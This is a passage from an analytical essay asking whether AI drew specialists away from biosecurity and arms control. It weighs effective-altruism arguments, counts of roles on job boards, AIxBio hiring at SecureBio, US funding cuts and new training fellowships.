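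Moving from arms control to AI is most like moving to nonproliferation for specialists who study AI in nuclear command systems. Arms control scholars who turned to nonproliferation could still use what they knew about uranium, warheads and inspections. Studying whether AI could give a false warning of a missile attack is similarly close to arms control. Testing a chatbot for dangerous chemistry or designing rules for data centres is much further from it.

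How scholars presented their work probably does not fully explain their funding in the 1990s either. Foundation support for research on arms control and peace fell after the Cold War and revived after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which suggests that funding depended on events as well as on scholars' choice of subject. Scholars who changed subject and still lost their grants are also less likely to appear in a history of the field.

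A more recent attempt to attach nuclear work to a popular cause had disappointing results. As part of its exit, MacArthur gave five organisations $3.1 million to study the security risks of using nuclear power to fight climate change. The grantees improved communication between the two communities, but the foundation's final evaluation found that philanthropic support for the subject remained limited. Many environmental funders still opposed nuclear power, and nuclear energy advocates and security specialists distrusted each other. Nuclear specialists who turn to AI may find donors more receptive, but AI funders will not necessarily pay for nuclear expertise.

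## Did AI draw people away from biosecurity?

Some people who work on catastrophic risks think that too many of their colleagues have gone into AI and too few into biosecurity. Their argument is about generalists who could work in either field, so it does not show that trained biosecurity specialists left for AI, and there is no known count of those who did. The evidence consists of opinion, one count of job advertisements, and organisations' reports of their own hiring and grants. Those reports suggest that as biosecurity work on AI grew, hiring also continued in the rest of the field.

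### The argument about generalists

The best-known versions of this claim come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Tyler John suspects that too many people concerned with global catastrophes have moved into making AI safe and reliable, and that too few work on biological threats. He thinks they are drawn by the higher status of AI work and the career value of experience with a new technology. Leading biosecurity specialists told him that they had a plan and funding but lacked entrepreneurial people who could run a big project. He wrote that such people do not need a background in biology, and that the next three to five who are undecided should choose biosecurity.

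One respondent offered a different explanation. Biosecurity has few good routes into work on the worst threats, partly because specialists worry that recruiting openly would spread dangerous information, and the case that biology could cause human extinction is less compelling than the case about AI. John accepted both points but still thought that social pressure, higher pay and the excitement of AI probably mattered more than arguments about extinction, as he said they had in his own choices. He agreed, though, that the biggest cause was probably biosecurity's failure to develop and attract talent, which would mean that AI mostly drew people whom biosecurity had never reached.

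Ajeya Cotra (2025) made a similar case in *Ajeya's Quick takes* in October, when she was a colleague of the biosecurity team at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. She thought AI was much more dangerous, but that biosecurity was more neglected and had more straightforward work to do. She was addressing people good at operations, analysis or writing, and especially engineers and physical scientists who would not make good machine learning researchers. They could help build organisations that detect pathogens, stockpile protective equipment or develop ways to sterilise air and surfaces. She added that biosecurity was not her field and that she was partly relying on a colleague's estimate of the danger.

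One person asked whether Cotra had left out other reasons to work on AI, such as making the most of its benefits or stopping someone from using it to seize power. She replied that people with those motives had a stronger case for staying in AI, but that most generalists in the field were working on AI takeover or misuse, which she thought were fair to compare with biosecurity. David Thorstad, a philosopher, questioned whether biology threatens humanity's survival at all. Another reply cited mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells, which might evade human immune defences.

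Neither John nor Cotra gives an example of a virologist or biodefence official who left for AI. Many of the generalists they describe may never have considered biosecurity, so the field would have missed a chance to recruit them without losing anyone it already had.

More people heavily involved in effective altruism probably worked on AI than on biosecurity even before the AI boom. One comparison, credited to Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, found that 18 per cent of them worked on AI alignment and 4 per cent on biosecurity. It apparently dates from the COVID-19 pandemic, which would put it before the release of ChatGPT.

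### Is the field short of people or of posts?

Chris Bakerlee, who works on biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, counts about 160 people worldwide whose full-time job is to reduce the risk that biology poses to humanity's survival. In *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk* (2026), he argues that the field urgently needs more, above all people who will take responsibility for a whole project. He thinks a lack of biology credentials rarely holds a project back. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* (2026), by a staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism writing in a personal capacity, also describes a shortage of people as the main constraint. It gives the same figure of 160, so it probably repeats Bakerlee's count rather than confirming it.

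The count covers a small part of biosecurity and leaves out most people in public health laboratories, government biodefence and hospital infection control, who deal with more ordinary dangers. But if it is roughly right, a few departures would matter a great deal. Eight in a year would be 5 per cent of the group, yet would not show up in a national survey of scientists' jobs.

Bakerlee and the other enthusiasts are also recruiting, so they have a reason to stress how much the field needs people. A young jobseeker who came to biosecurity in 2023 describes the opposite problem, in which courses and short research projects are easy to find but moving on to a permanent job is much harder than newcomers expect. Even some training programmes are closed to recent graduates. The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship requires a graduate degree, enrolment in a doctoral programme or three years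 of relevant experience. The people who get jobs tend to have a further degree, although older colleagues often tell students not to bother with one.

A member of staff at 80,000 Hours answered with figures from its job board, which listed 287 biosecurity roles in 2025.

| Experience level given for the role | Roles in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Entry level only | 32 |
| Entry level or junior | 12 |
| Junior (1–4 years) | 69 |
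| Junior or mid-career | 31 |
| Mid-career (5–9 years) | 73 |
| Mid-career or senior | 20 |
| Senior (10 years or more) | 40 |
| Several levels | 10 |

About half of the roles, 144 of the 287, were open to people with less than five years' experience. The staff member agreed that junior people had few opportunities, but did not think this was because employers preferred experience. Another reader pointed out that the board shows what employers asked for, not whom they hired. If experienced people are getting the junior roles, the figures overstate how open the field is.

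The jobseeker added that many junior roles also accepted senior candidates or required a master's degree or doctorate, and guessed that a young person without a doctorate could realistically compete for at most five to ten of the entry-level posts at any one time. These impressions come from one job search, mainly in the United States. There are counterexamples, such as SecureBio's pathogen-detection team, which wanted a bioinformatics engineer with two years' experience and did not ask for an advanced degree. The board's staff choose which jobs to list and may miss some, and even a complete list would not show how many qualified people applied for each post.

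### Too few founders, too many applicants

A field can lack both experienced people and junior posts, as the last two sections explained for arms control. In biosecurity, the shortage of experienced people helps cause the shortage of junior posts, because it leaves fewer people to start organisations that could hire graduates.

Suppose a funder will pay for three new projects, each with a founder and four junior staff, but finds only one capable founder. The field gets five jobs instead of 15. If 40 graduates apply for the four junior posts, 36 are turned away even though the funder still lacks people to lead projects. These numbers are invented, but the situation matches the complaints of both funders and job seekers. Coefficient Giving expects to make more than $100 million in biosecurity grants in 2026, and finds that people with exciting proposals are often too slow to ask for money.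 It has also said that its grantmaking on catastrophic risks is limited more by staff than by funding, with each grantmaker responsible for over $10 million a year on average.

Supervision is scarce too. A small nonprofit with urgent work would rather hire someone who can contribute immediately than train a beginner. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* reports that finding mentors was the biggest constraint on all of the mentored research programmes its author has helped run. More fellowship money would not solve that quickly, because the people who could mentor are the same few who run the projects.

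This makes the argument about generalists more important. In the invented example, if an AI organisation hires one of the 40 graduates, biosecurity loses almost nothing. If it hires the only founder, the field loses all five jobs, even though she may have no training in biology. AI safety groups also want generalists like her. Participants quoted in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* suggested that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist roles within weeks, but that the judgement and contacts those roles need take years to acquire. Someone who runs a careers course for experienced professionals was surprised to hear of a shortage, since many people on the course wanted to work in AI safety. The problem may therefore lie partly in how employers find and judge candidates.

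It is also uncertain whether the rejected graduates include some of the missing founders. Bakerlee looks for commitment, good judgement and the drive to get things done, which are hard to judge from an application form. The only way to find out might be to give some inexperienced people small projects and see how they do, which would take even more of the mentors' time.

### Did AIxBio grow at the expense of other work?

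Much of biosecurity has little to do with AI models. In *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding*, Abbey, who works on Coefficient Giving's programme for attracting people to its fields, lists four kinds of defence that would work against almost any pathogen: protective equipment such as respirators, physical barriers and sterilisation (including air disinfection), early detection, and the rapid development of drugs and vaccines. If AIxBio had grown by taking people from these areas, they would probably have shrunk or struggled to hire.

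AIxBio has grown. SecureBio's AI group tripled its headcount in 2025, according to *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), which does not give the starting number. *GCBR Organization Updates, June 2026* (Tessa and Anemone, 2026), a newsletter about catastrophic biological risks, lists eight new staff at Active Site, a group that studies the use of AI in synthetic biology.

But SecureBio's other main team grew over the same period. This team, known as the Nucleic Acid Observatory until SecureBio renamed it, looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. Good Ventures' *SecureBio* (2025) records a $3.43 million grant to the team in February 2025. After Open Philanthropy awarded it funding, the team advertised four roles, including one to find partners who would pay for and use its technology. By November, SecureBio was sampling wastewater at 31 sites in 19 cities and had hired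 people to lead its laboratory work, partnerships and response to threats (SecureBio, 2025).

Two teams at one organisation provide little evidence about a whole field, and the detection team might have grown faster if SecureBio had not been expanding its AI work. But some of the AI group's money would probably never have gone to wastewater sampling. Mueller and Donoughe mention licences sold to AI developers, a contract with the American government's AI testing centre and a share in one with the European Union's AI Office. The group's multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, though, could have paid for detection. The AI group also spent some of its time on the older detection work, helping to build a tool that sorts suspicious genetic sequences and passes the most worrying ones to human experts.

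*GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) names 11 employers that were looking for staff or contractors. Four, including Google DeepMind, wanted people to work on AI risks or safeguards. A fifth, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, wanted contractors for both AI and biosecurity. The other six advertised jobs that did not mention AI, such as researching respirators and indoor air at the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity, and leading the science at a new $500 million fund that aims to end respiratory infections. This is one issue of a newsletter for a small network, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, but it does show that employers outside AIxBio had money for new staff.

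Concern about AI may even have brought in some of that money. Coefficient Giving says it wants to spend more, and faster, because advances in AI and biotechnology have made biological threats more urgent. Its request for proposals covers air filters, disinfectant vapours and stockpiles of protective equipment as well as safeguards for AI models. A breakdown of the $100 million by type of work, compared with earlier years, would be the best single test of whether AIxBio is displacing other biosecurity work, but the request does not include one.

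AIxBio has its clearest lead in training. Abbey found a handful of AIxBio programmes but little material on the four kinds of defence, and knew of only one organisation devoted entirely to bringing people into biosecurity. A graduate who wanted a funded fellowship to learn about pandemics might therefore have ended up studying AI models.

Whether AIxBio work counts as leaving biosecurity depends on what the specialist did before. Bakerlee's list includes regular attempts to get past the safeguards of AI companies and DNA manufacturers, and demonstrations showing politicians how AI could help someone design a pathogen. The other eight projects range from homemade respirators to food stockpiles, and none is mainly about AI. A virologist who moves from screening DNA orders to testing AI safeguards is still trying to keep dangerous biology away from people who might misuse it. An engineer who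 stops designing respirators to build AI demonstrations also stays in biosecurity, but the respirator work may go undone.

A count of the whole field would not show that second loss. Another estimate from within the field suggests that possibly fewer than 30 of Bakerlee's 160 people work on physical defences, detection and countermeasures. If three of them switched to testing AI models, the total would stay at 160 while the smaller group lost at least a tenth of its people. The figure of 30 looks low, given that SecureBio's detection programme has four people for swab collection alone, so it presumably depends on a strict definition of who counts.

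John's real complaint may be about this kind of shift within biosecurity. He says most of the few people working on the worst biological threats are trying to restrict access to dangerous materials and information, or testing AI models. He expects the restrictions to fail and the tests to be useful mainly for frightening politicians, because anyone can strip the safeguards from published models. Someone who trusts safeguards more would find this division of labour sensible, and they would have a case, since respirators and air filters don't stop an attacker from making a pathogen.

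### Cuts to government and research

The American government has given biosecurity workers reasons to leave that are unrelated to AI. *Reasons to be pessimistic (and optimistic) on the future of biosecurity* reports that the proposed federal budget for 2026 would cut $361 million from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop drugs and vaccines for emergencies. By comparison, Coefficient Giving expects to make more than $100 million in biosecurity grants in 2026. Congress sets the final budget, but companies that depend on BARDA may stop hiring as soon as they hear of the proposed cut.

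Private investors have replaced some public money. The same article names three new biosecurity companies, working on data analysis, treatments for engineered pathogens and DNA screening, that had recently raised a total of $49 million. Its author was sure the companies were worth having but could not see who would buy their products, since government agencies are the usual customers for this kind of public protection. If those agencies have less to spend, jobs at the companies may not last.

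University laboratories are under pressure too. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan: Spring 2026*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that as cuts to American research funding took effect, some laboratories could continue their existing work but not start anything new. A laboratory in that position has no reason to take on another researcher. Her earlier paper, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, which drew on interviews and discussions with 21 experts, raised the possibility that cuts to public research and large private investments in AI would together move work from universities to industry or out of the United States.

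The Association of Public Health Laboratories' *2025 in Review* (2025) describes severe funding cuts and critical shortages of laboratory staff that year. These laboratories are often the first to identify an outbreak, so unfilled posts there directly weaken biosecurity. The association does not blame AI companies for the shortages, and those companies would have little need for most laboratory technicians.

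There is no known count of the biosecurity specialists who left the federal government in 2025 and 2026. The GAO's figures on federal job losses make it likely that many did, but the figures are for whole agencies and don't show how many of the people who left worked on biosecurity or where they went.

As in nuclear policy, some specialists may have lost their jobs before they joined AI employers. Without AI jobs to move to, a microbiologist whose federal programme had closed might have gone into pharmaceuticals and taken her knowledge of biological threats out of public service.

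AI companies are also hiring biologists for work unrelated to governance. Teran describes Anthropic's purchase of a drug-discovery start-up and OpenAI's release of GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and medical research, in April 2026. Biologists who join such projects have moved into AI but not into AI governance, and most probably never worked in biosecurity. Counting them as a loss to biosecurity would overstate how many people the field has lost to AI.

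### Moving from AI into biosecurity

By 2026, organisations that train people for AI safety were starting to train them for biosecurity as well. MATS, an AI safety training programme, had a biosecurity group in July. SPAR, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, added a biosecurity track. The research organisation Pivotal opened a Frontier Biodefense Fellowship for at least 20 people, which emphasised physical defences over tests of AI models. If Pivotal filled those places and all the fellows stayed in the field, they could add about an eighth to Bakerlee's 160.

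Other programmes are for people who already have a career. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, relaunched its biosecurity course and started a fellowship to find entrepreneurs. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, offers a mid-career biodefence course, and Coefficient Giving pays individuals to move into biosecurity even if they have no project in mind.

One experienced organiser thinks biosecurity recruited poorly until recently, and attributes AI safety's success more to about four years of hard work by its organisers than to ChatGPT. If so, biosecurity could copy much of what worked, though AI safety also had more jobs to offer its recruits.

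These programmes show that funders and organisers want people to move into biosecurity, but they don't show how many have. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* says that many of its author's friends and collaborators have recently taken jobs in the field or in recruiting for it, but does not say how many, or how many of them came from AI. Several of the programmes also lead back towards AI, because they are for AIxBio research. A machine learning engineer who completes one of these and then tests models for biological dangers has added biology to her AI work, and may never work on physical defences such as stockpiling respirators.

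The MATS group would be worth following because its members chose biosecurity within a programme set up for AI safety. If most of them were working on detection or protective equipment two years later, the AI safety field would be supplying people to the part of biosecurity with the greatest staff shortage. If most had instead joined AI developers, the programme would mainly have trained people to do biological testing for AI companies.
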